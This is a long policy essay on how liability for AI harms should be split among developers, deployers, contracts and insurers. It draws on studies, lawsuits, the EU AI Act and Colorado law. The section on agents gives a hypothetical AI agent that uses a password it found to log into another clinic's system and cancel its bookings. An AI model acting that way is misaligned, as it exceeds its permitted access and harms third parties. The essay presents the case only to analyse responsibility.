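The effect of a liability reform also depends on which rule it changes. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Currie and MacLeod examined millions of American births between 1989 and 2001. Complications increased where states capped damages, but fell where states limited the rule that lets a patient recover the whole loss from any one defendant. The second reform may have reduced complications by making each defendant pay for more of the harm caused by its own mistakes.

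Doctors are an imperfect comparison for AI companies because insurance usually covers the damages doctors owe. A developer that pays from its own funds may respond more strongly to liability. It can also fix a flaw once for millions of users, whereas a hospital has to change the habits of many staff.

Research on innovation is just as mixed. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that patents for medical devices fell by roughly 14 per cent in states that limited doctors' liability. Doctors who face less risk of a lawsuit may have less reason to buy devices that make treatment safer.

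In a later study of medical implants, Galasso and Luo (2022) found that liability can also suppress innovation. Around 1990, after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed began suing DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers. Patents for implants fell by more than a third relative to other medical devices. Patents for the materials did not fall significantly, so the harm was to innovation by the suppliers' customers. AI developers could likewise restrict sales if selling a model cheaply to a medical software company exposed them to very large claims.

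An older study helps explain the difference. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending, and found that moderate liability went with more research and very high liability with less. The studies do not support a general claim that lawsuits stifle innovation, but they give lawmakers reason to worry about liability out of proportion to a supplier's role.

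### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

Character.AI announced new safety features around the time Garcia sued in October 2024, including messages that direct users to a suicide-prevention line. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it described a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raine family sued in August 2025 and introduced them the following month.

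This sequence is consistent with the lawsuits having made the companies more careful, but other pressures arrived at the same time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from both companies about how their chatbots affect children, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban on open-ended chats for teenagers. The companies had probably started work on some features before the lawsuits, since a parental control system takes more than a week to build.

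Meta is a rough comparison because it announced chatbot changes without first facing a prominent lawsuit over a chatbot user's death. After a Reuters investigation of its chatbot rules and criticism from senators, it announced in August 2025 that its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. But Meta was already facing many lawsuits over teenagers' use of its social networks, so it may have been trying to avoid more.

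## Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

The injury to the patient with the penicillin allergy would usually involve the developer, the medical software company and the hospital. The medical software company is a downstream modifier, a firm that adapts a developer's model before anyone deploys it. Each company can truthfully say that another could have prevented the injury. The rule for dividing responsibility determines who pays this patient and affects which companies have a reason to protect future patients.

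### Five principles that can point to different companies

The most natural principle is that whoever could have prevented the harm should answer for it. This excludes bystanders but doesn't determine which of the three companies should answer, because each controlled part of what went wrong.

When the developer and deployer otherwise seem equally responsible, what each of them knew can decide the question. If the developer's tests showed that the model drops rare details and the developer told nobody, it seems more responsible than a hospital that had no warning. However, a rule based on actual knowledge would reward companies for not testing. Courts often avoid this by considering what a company should have known.

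Foreseeability, a related principle, works poorly for general-purpose models. The developer could foresee that someone would use its model on medical text and that some summaries would leave things out, but not that this hospital would let doctors prescribe from the summary alone. Almost any accident with a general-purpose model is foreseeable in outline but hardly any is in detail, so whether a court finds an accident foreseeable depends on how precisely it describes the accident.

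It also seems fair that those who profit from a risk should pay for it. Suppose the developer earns two cents from each summary, while the hospital saves ten minutes of a doctor's time. The hospital gains far more, so under this principle it would pay most of the damages, even though it knows less about the model than the developer does.

Economists tend to favour holding responsible the company that can prevent the harm most cheaply, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". If the software company could display the allergy list beside every summary for $5,000, and the developer would have to spend $5 million on retraining, the software company should act, regardless of which company knew more or earned more. This principle is the most useful of the five for preventing accidents, but it can mislead when two companies should both take precautions.

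### Upstream, downstream or shared

One reason to hold the developer responsible is that it can fix a flaw for every customer at once. If 500 hospitals use a model, a $1 million fix costs $2,000 per hospital, which may be less than each would spend guarding against the flaw. Developers also know the most about their models, and they are few enough for a regulator to supervise closely.

A developer cannot police every use of a general-purpose model, just as a steelmaker cannot inspect every bridge built with its steel. If the developer had to pay for every accident involving its model, it might stop selling to hospitals, much as DuPont restricted sales to makers of medical implants.

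Deployers, such as a hospital and its software supplier, choose what a model is used for. The same model may be harmless when it drafts appointment letters and dangerous when it summarises allergies, and only the deployers know which it is doing. Holding them responsible also leaves developers free to offer general tools. But it makes hospitals answer for flaws they cannot see, and developers may do less to make their models safe if they know that someone else has to.

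Sharing responsibility makes the most sense when each company can take a worthwhile precaution that the others can't. But lawsuits take longer with more defendants, and each company may assume that another is doing the checking.

The patient may also find that one of the companies is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, she can recover her whole loss from any of the companies responsible, and that company then has to pursue the others for their shares. Without this rule, if a court puts 60 per cent of the responsibility on a bankrupt software company, she loses 60 per cent of her compensation. With it, however, a developer with 10 per cent of the responsibility could have to pay everything because it has the most money.

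### One accident and two precautions

A simple example shows how the division of responsibility affects safety. Suppose the developer sells directly to the hospital, so only two companies are involved. An accident would cost $1 million, and each company can take one precaution. The developer's precaution would cost $12,000 and the hospital's would cost $18,000.

| Who takes care | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total expected cost |
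|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | 6% | $60,000 | $12,000 | $72,000 |
| Hospital only | 5% | $50,000 | $18,000 | $68,000 |
| Both | 2% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

The best outcome is for both the developer and the deployer to take care. We assume for now that the two companies cannot make a deal about safety, and that whoever is liable pays in full.

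If only the hospital is liable, the developer takes no precautions, because they would cost it $12,000 and save it nothing. The hospital spends $18,000 to cut its expected damages from $100,000 to $50,000, so the total cost is $68,000. If only the developer is liable, only the developer takes precautions, and the total cost is $72,000.

Now suppose the developer and the hospital split any damages equally. If the hospital is already taking care, the developer's precaution costs $12,000 and prevents another $30,000 of expected harm, which saves the developer $15,000. If the developer is already taking care, the hospital's precaution costs $18,000 and prevents $40,000 of expected harm, which saves the hospital $20,000. Each saves more than it spends, so both take care, and the total falls to $50,000.

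The developer takes care if it bears at least 40 per cent of the damages, and the hospital does if it bears at least 45 per cent. Both therefore take care when the developer's share is between 40 and 55 per cent, so the split does not have to be exactly equal.

If the developer's precaution costs $20,000 instead, it is still worth taking, because it prevents $30,000 of harm. With both precautions the total would be $58,000, compared with $68,000 if only the hospital takes care. But under an equal split the developer would spend $20,000 to save $15,000, so it would not take the precaution. Adjusting the split cannot solve this, because the developer would have to bear two-thirds of the damages before it took care and the hospital would still have to bear 45 per cent, which adds up to more than 100 per cent.

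A negligence rule can do better. Suppose the developer pays all the damages if it skipped a precaution that due care required, and otherwise the hospital pays. Skipping the precaution would expose the developer to $50,000 in expected damages even if the hospital is careful, so the developer spends $20,000 on the precaution. The hospital then has to pay for any remaining accidents, so it spends $18,000 to cut its expected damages from $60,000 to $20,000. Each party bears the full cost of its own carelessness, which no percentage split can achieve. But the court has to establish that the developer's precaution was available and worth its price.

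### How audits change the answer

The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that the companies cannot make a deal. When only the hospital is liable, it takes care and expects to pay $50,000 in damages. If the developer took care too, that would fall to $20,000, so the hospital would pay up to $30,000 for the developer's precaution. The precaution costs the developer only $12,000, so any price between $12,000 and $30,000 leaves both better off. The deal is still worth making if the precaution costs $20,000. It lowers the total cost as far as the best possible rule would, even though the developer is not liable for anything.

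The hospital will pay for the extra tests only if it can verify that the developer ran them. Otherwise, the developer could take the money, skip the tests and hand over the same model. If the hospital refuses to pay because it suspects this, the total goes back to $68,000.

The more reliably a hospital can check a developer's work through disclosure and audits, the weaker the case for making the developer liable alongside the hospital. A small clinic would never negotiate its own tests with a frontier developer, but it could choose a model with a trustworthy audit and pay a little more for it. As long as such audits are rare, putting all the liability on deployers gives developers too little reason to take care.

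### A model of doctors who can check the AI

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach a similar conclusion with a fuller economic model. It has two players, a developer and an expert who uses AI at work, such as a doctor. They move in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its AI more reliable than a publicly known baseline, and sets a price. The doctor sees the price but not the spending.
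2. The doctor decides whether to buy the AI.
3. The AI recommends for or against a risky treatment. When it is reliable, the recommendation is correct. When it hallucinates, the recommendation is no better than a coin toss, so an AI that is reliable 80 per cent of the time is right 90 per cent of the time.
4. The doctor can pay to check the recommendation, which catches some hallucinations but not all of them, and then chooses the risky treatment or a safe one.

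A bad outcome harms the patient by more than the doctor gains from the treatment. It also damages the doctor's reputation, whoever pays compensation.

If the doctor is liable for harm, they check the AI exactly when checking is worth the effort. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it does not have to pay for the harm and the doctor won't pay more for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, though less than would be ideal, and the doctor often checks too little because the developer pays for mistakes.

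Developer liability can also make doctors too cautious about using AI. Some expect that they would have little reason to check the AI if they used it, so they worry about their reputations and decide not to use it.

De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable can be better than making the developer liable only if it leads to worthwhile checking. This happens when the baseline technology is good enough to use but not to trust without checking. Above a certain baseline level, developer liability is always better, so the best rule may change as AI improves. For less dangerous treatments, where the doctor would follow a favourable recommendation without checking it under either rule, developer liability is better at every baseline level.

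Better checking by doctors can make the AI less reliable. Suppose the risky treatment would harm 30 per cent of patients, at a cost of $1 million each. If doctors do not check, each extra percentage point of reliability saves a liable developer $1,500 in expected damages per patient. If doctors check and catch 80 per cent of hallucinations, it saves only $300, so the developer has less reason to invest in reliability.

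The most important assumption is that the developer's spending is secret. When De Chiara and colleagues drop this assumption and let everyone see the AI's accuracy, making the doctor liable produces the ideal amounts of investment and checking. The hospital that could verify the developer's precaution was in the same position.

Another option is to make the developer liable only if the doctor checked the summary. In one model, this rule leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift the blame. A real hospital might respond by having doctors tick a box after every summary, and a court would struggle to tell which doctors had read the record. Sharing the damages is a compromise, because making the doctor pay a larger share improves checking but reduces the developer's investment.

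The model has a single developer with no competitors, and both sides can afford to pay for any harm. With competition, a developer might invest to protect its reputation even without liability. The results are therefore more useful for explaining the trade-off than for deciding how a legislature should divide liability.

### Minimum safety levels for both companies

Liability applies after an accident, but a regulator can also set minimum safety levels in advance. Laufer and colleagues analyse a game in which the regulator first announces these minimums. The developer and the specialist that adapts its model then agree how to share revenue, before either invests in safety. If either firm withdraws, neither earns anything.

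As the earlier example showed, a weak minimum imposed only on the specialist can backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of the game, at least one such minimum backfires whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. Their simulations suggest that the danger is greater when the developer's share is larger.

They also prove that slightly higher minimum safety levels for both firms can increase both firms' earnings. Without regulation, each firm in the earlier example earned 3 and the product reached safety level 2. If a regulator requires level 1.5 from the developer and level 3 from the finished product, each firm earns 3.75, because customers pay more for the safer product.

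The firms could not reliably reach this outcome by promising each other to do more. Once the developer has delivered 1.5 units of safety, the specialist does best by adding 1 unit instead of the promised 1.5. The specialist then earns 4 and the developer earns 2.75, which is less than the developer would have earned without the agreement. A developer that expects this will not make the first move. A law that binds both firms removes the temptation to do less than promised, which may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

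In a simulation with one developer and three specialists, regulating only the specialists made two of the three products less safe, while regulating only the developer made all three slightly safer. Setting minimum safety standards for both preserved that gain and further improved the least safe product.

These results depend on customers paying for safety and on the regulator being able to measure it, and neither is certain for frontier models. The game also leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as cyberattack victims, so it does not show how high the minimums should be.

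### How the EU divides duties

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the companies that develop AI systems and those that deploy them. Its strictest rules for products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans.

| Role | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits, on top of its duties to the AI Office and the public |
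| Company that sells a high-risk system | Manage risks, control data quality, test accuracy, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and alert the seller if it appears dangerous |

Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

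A deployer takes on the seller's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. For example, if a hospital's personnel department starts using a general chatbot to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the hospital has to do the risk management and testing that the law requires of a company selling recruitment software. The original supplier has to cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. That exception makes sense for a supplier that never wanted its system used this way, but it also lets a supplier avoid helping by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

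For the underlying model, the test is how much computing power the changes use. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning on clinical notes would normally take a tiny fraction of that, so the medical software company would be responsible for its product but not for the model inside it. Computing power is a poor basis for this test because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards that took the developer months to build.

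An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply, so for at least the next year EU law places a larger share of responsibility on them than legislators originally planned.

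### What remains of Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given both developers and deployers a duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by automated systems. The act never took effect. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the new law dropped this duty, among other provisions.

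The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations and training data, and explain how to monitor it. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If the tool contributes to a decision against someone, the deployer must explain its role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

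The law also requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer in suits under the state's discrimination laws, according to how much each contributed to the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. A company that supplies a component without knowing it will end up in such a tool does not count as a developer. This protects a developer of general-purpose AI from liability for unforeseen uses, but also gives it a reason not to find out what its customers are doing.

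The attorney general enforces the rest of the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

Enforcement of Colorado's new AI law may start late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law. In June, LawFuel reported that a court's stay on enforcement also covered the new law. The stay would last until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI would not file until the state had finished writing its rules.

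The penicillin patient would gain almost nothing from the Colorado law, which deals with discrimination, not physical injury. The law largely exempts tools that only summarise information for a person to review, and it exempts most health-care providers from its main duties. Her hospital would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

### Air Canada's chatbot

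Courts and tribunals have begun to divide responsibility without special AI laws. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give the discount after a trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

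In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

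The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. Still, deployers elsewhere would find it hard to escape the reasoning that a company is responsible for what the chatbot on its website tells customers. Moffatt did not sue whoever built the chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether Air Canada could pass on any of the cost. Suing only the airline suited Moffatt, who would have had little chance of working out whether the error came from the model, the software around it or the airline's own settings.

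### The case against Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells a platform for screening job applicants, instead of the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and that every employer rejected him, often within minutes.

US discrimination law mainly covers employers, but it also covers their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could pursue Workday as an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving claims that the software affected groups unequally without justification.

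Lin based the ruling on what the software did, writing that it was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying the employers' criteria by rote. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends this reasoning. An agent normally works under the control of the company that hired it. Chang argues that employers have enough control over Workday, even though they cannot inspect its algorithms, because they can switch off features, overrule recommendations or end the contract. Chang would draw the line between software that influences who gets hired and a database that only stores applications.

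In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that this required Mobley to meet only a low bar. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that Lin let claims under California law continue in June 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case was over, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

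More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and argues there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

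If Mobley wins, the employers may still be liable, because the law can hold both an employer and its agent responsible. The case also shows why an injured person might prefer to sue the developer. Someone rejected by 100 employers would otherwise need 100 lawsuits, each against a company that may have seen only a small part of the pattern.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of its control, because it can no longer withdraw the model or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. Its last effective precaution is therefore deciding whether to publish, whereas a developer that offers its model only through its own servers can still correct a dangerous flaw after release.

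One response is to hold people who modify a model responsible for what they change. EU law leans this way. Its new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the defects. This approach works for the medical software company, which can be identified and can probably pay damages, but not for an anonymous person who strips a model's safeguards and uses it in a cyberattack. If the law cannot hold that person liable, only the precautions the developer takes before publishing the model can reduce the harm.

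Holding the developer liable for every later misuse would go too far, because it would probably end the publication of capable models, including those that do little harm. A narrower rule would hold the developer responsible for what it could have discovered before publishing. If a competent test would have shown that a few hours of fine-tuning produce a useful assistant for making a pathogen, the developer should be held responsible for skipping it. The case for blaming the developer is much weaker if a criminal later combines the model with tools that did not exist when the model was published.

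Open weights also help in dividing responsibility, because anyone can test the model without the developer's permission, which makes its accuracy easier to observe. In De Chiara and colleagues' analysis, this strengthens the argument for making deployers liable. But few hospitals have the expertise to run such tests, so someone else would have to do so and publish the results.

### Agents that act on their own

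An AI agent can act before anyone checks its work, whereas a summary has no effect until a doctor reads it. Suppose the hospital gives an agent access to its email and booking system and tells it to clear a backlog of appointments. The agent finds a password in an old message, logs in to another clinic's system and cancels that clinic's bookings to free up a scanner. The hospital chose the task and the permissions, while the developer trained the agent and so influenced whether it would use a password it happened to find. The second clinic had no dealings with the hospital or the developer.

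Dividing responsibility according to what each party controls is a reasonable starting point. A hospital that deploys an AI agent should answer for giving it access the task did not need, and the developer should answer if the agent breaks into systems when given ordinary instructions. But the two failures can be hard to separate, because an agent's conduct depends on its training, its instructions and what it encounters. Detailed logs would help, and both parties would have a reason to keep them under a rule presuming that any missing logs would have counted against the party responsible for them.

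The agent's speed also weakens the case for relying on the deployer. De Chiara and colleagues' argument for making the user liable depends on checking taking little enough effort to be worthwhile. If hospital staff had to review hundreds of actions an hour, the hospital would lose most of the benefit of using an agent. As checking becomes less practical, more responsibility should move to the developer, unless the hospital can limit the agent in advance, for example by blocking its access to outside systems.

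An agent cannot pay damages, so Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would leave the second clinic with nobody to sue. Joint and several liability would suit the clinic best, because it could recover its full damages from whichever company it could identify, and the two companies could then use the logs to dispute their shares. When a developer runs its own agents, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face hack, it is also the deployer and has no customer to share responsibility with.

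## Contracts and insurance

A court may order a hospital to compensate a patient, but contracts and insurance often determine which company ends up paying. The hospital may recover the money from its software supplier or an insurer. A developer can use its terms of business to pass costs to its customers, which gives it less reason to prevent future injuries.

### What developers' terms say

Most AI companies' terms include a liability cap, which limits how much one party can claim from the other. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer can claim no more than the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a tracker's record of OpenAI's agreement, describes a similar 12-month cap that does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

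Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and gives no warranty that their answers are accurate. Customers must judge whether a person should review the answers, and must warn their own users to check facts independently.

Developers also restrict how customers use their models, usually through a usage policy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, although the company sells a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare. The terms also make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf.

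An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify customers against intellectual property claims over a model's output, but not against claims for injuries. In return, Anthropic's customers must cover claims against Anthropic related to their data or to uses that break its usage policy. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which a new agreement replaced in January 2026, required customers to cover any claim related to an application they had built.

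Anthropic's liability cap does not apply to indemnities, so a customer that breaks the usage policy could owe Anthropic far more than it could claim from Anthropic for an ordinary failure. Anthropic also takes on unlimited liability for customers' copyright disputes, and its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing disclosed uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

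### Following a $1 million judgment

Suppose the penicillin patient wins $1 million from the hospital. Over the previous year, the hospital paid the medical software company $200,000, and the software company paid the developer $60,000. The developer's terms cap its liability at 12 months of fees. The table shows who pays if each company can prove that its supplier broke their contract.

| The software company's promise to the hospital | Hospital pays | Software company pays | Developer pays |
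|---|---|---|---|
| Damages up to 12 months of fees | $800,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| An uncapped indemnity for injuries | $0 | $940,000 | $60,000 |

The developer would probably pay nothing, because it never promised that its model was accurate. Even if it paid $60,000, that would be only 6 per cent of the judgment. In the earlier example with two precautions, the developer took care only if it bore at least 40 per cent of the damages.

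Liability caps can still make sense. A developer that accepted a million-dollar risk for a $60,000 customer would have to raise its prices, and both parties might prefer a cap if the customer can prevent the harm more cheaply. But standard terms apply the same cap regardless of who can prevent the harm more cheaply, and a small software company has little power to negotiate.

Separate contracts can also leave gaps between suppliers. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, proposes naming exactly one accountable party for each component of an AI system. If an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data, the developer would be accountable for the model's vulnerability to such tricks and the deployer for which data the chatbot could access. This would make it clearer who has to fix what, but the companies would still have to agree on how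 to divide the costs when both had failed.

### Why the patient can ignore the cap

The patient did not agree to the contract between the software company and the developer, so its cap does not limit what she can claim. If she proves her case against the developer, she can recover the full $1 million from it. The developer might then demand the money from the software company under the indemnity, but the patient keeps her compensation whether or not the software company can pay.

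The contract could still affect her case indirectly. If the developer told customers in its terms not to use the model for treatment, it can argue that it gave a proper warning and that the software company ignored it.

People who use an AI product directly are in a weaker position because they usually have to accept its terms, including any liability disclaimers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that American courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the 20th century, but that software companies can still rely on them.

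### How insurance can reward or weaken care

Suppose the hospital has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a $1 million lawsuit over its summaries. Reviewing a sample each month would cost $10,000 a year and cut the chance to 2 per cent. Without insurance, the hospital gains from the review because it saves $30,000 in expected damages. If it buys full insurance at a fixed price, the review saves it nothing, so the hospital may skip it. Economists call this moral hazard.

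The insurer can restore the incentive by charging hospitals $25,000 less if they do the review, or by refusing to insure those that don't. It can also set a deductible, which is the first part of any loss and is paid by the hospital. The review would save the hospital an average of $12,000 a year with a $400,000 deductible, which would make it worthwhile, but only $6,000 with a $200,000 deductible, which would not.

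To offer a discount, the insurer needs to know that the hospital does the review, so it might require an audit. Insurers could require audits of developers too. An insurer has more reason than the developer to choose a demanding auditor, because it has to pay for the harm if the auditor misses a danger.

Insurance gives companies little reason to prevent harm that they would not otherwise have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) made this point in comments on the draft California report, which had suggested that insurance could work without liability.

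### What insurers cover in 2026

Many businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when they injure people or damage property. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The definition of generative AI in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any trained model that can create text, so the hospital's note-summarising software would count as generative AI.

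State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to a report by The Information cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). By April, at least six major insurers had filed their own exclusions, while two underwriting agents at Lloyd's of London were selling the cover that others had dropped (The Intelligence Council, 2026, *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve*). Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch also compete to offer AI insurance or help insurers price it, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

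Many businesses may not know whether they have cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (Jones Day, 2026) suggests that some older types of policy, such as cyber or property insurance, may cover business lost when an AI system fails. But Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies.

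Even the largest developers cannot insure all their risks. Anthropic warned in its filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers reports.

An uninsured company pays for its own mistakes, so exclusions do not necessarily make companies less careful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that insurers' withdrawal of AI coverage could push companies to adopt stronger safety standards. The greater danger is to injured people, because a small deployer may have neither insurance nor enough money to compensate them.

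### Whether insurers have reduced risk elsewhere

The evidence on whether insurance reduces risk comes from outside AI and is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer still. But the paper also cites strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and a study in which insurers mostly taught employers how to avoid discrimination lawsuits rather than how to run a fairer workplace.

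American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers liable for injuries. Trout attributes much of the decline to insurers' inspectors and safety engineers. However, machinery and working practices were also improving, so the decline alone does not show how much insurers contributed.

Cyber insurance is probably the closest comparison to AI insurance, because insurers also had to deal with a fast-changing technology. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' cyber risk. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had little data. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that often missed whether a company had set up its protections properly. Most based their prices on a company's revenue or industry, so improving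 security often earned no discount.

Cyber insurers also struggled to learn which security measures worked. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes did not want investigators to record what had gone wrong, because the victims of a data breach could use the findings in court. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as multi-factor authentication. The business is also profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, they paid out only 32.4 per cent of premiums in claims, according to Trout's longer study. That low share suggests that insurers charged enough to cover their losses, but it isn't evidence that their customers suffered fewer attacks.

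Cyber insurers' existing requirements may not help much with AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says that standard cyber protections did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

Schwarcz and Wolff recommend mandatory incident reporting, partly because it would give insurers better data. California's new incident reports will be of limited use to insurers because they are confidential.

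### Losses that arrive all at once

Insurance works best when many customers face similar but separate risks. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and if the claims are unrelated, it will pay between $90 million and $110 million in most years.

Now suppose every hospital uses the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a flaw that leads to a claim at all of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion. Collecting that much from premiums of $120 million a year would take more than 80 years. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that AI could cause this kind of loss because so many businesses depend on a few companies' models.

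Insurers often withdraw after a very large loss. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. According to Trout, construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without this cover, and the US government had to step in.

Rare disasters are also hard to price because insurers have few past cases to learn from. Still, they have sometimes made good estimates with little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout finds that insurers do much worse with dangers that nobody has thought of, and advanced AI could produce some of those.

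### Should governments make insurance compulsory?

In the 2025 study, Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to buy large amounts of insurance against specific catastrophic risks. A developer could not meet this requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary, because it would still carry the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but did this research before joining.

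Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own, as nuclear plant operators did. The mutual could inspect its members and fund safety research that benefits all of them. If developers failed to form one, the government could force insurance companies to offer cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

The main objection is that insurers may not be able to price the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could reliably tell a careful AI company from a careless one. If the price is too low, insurance makes dangerous development cheaper. If insurers refuse to sell coverage at any price, a rule requiring it would stop development altogether.

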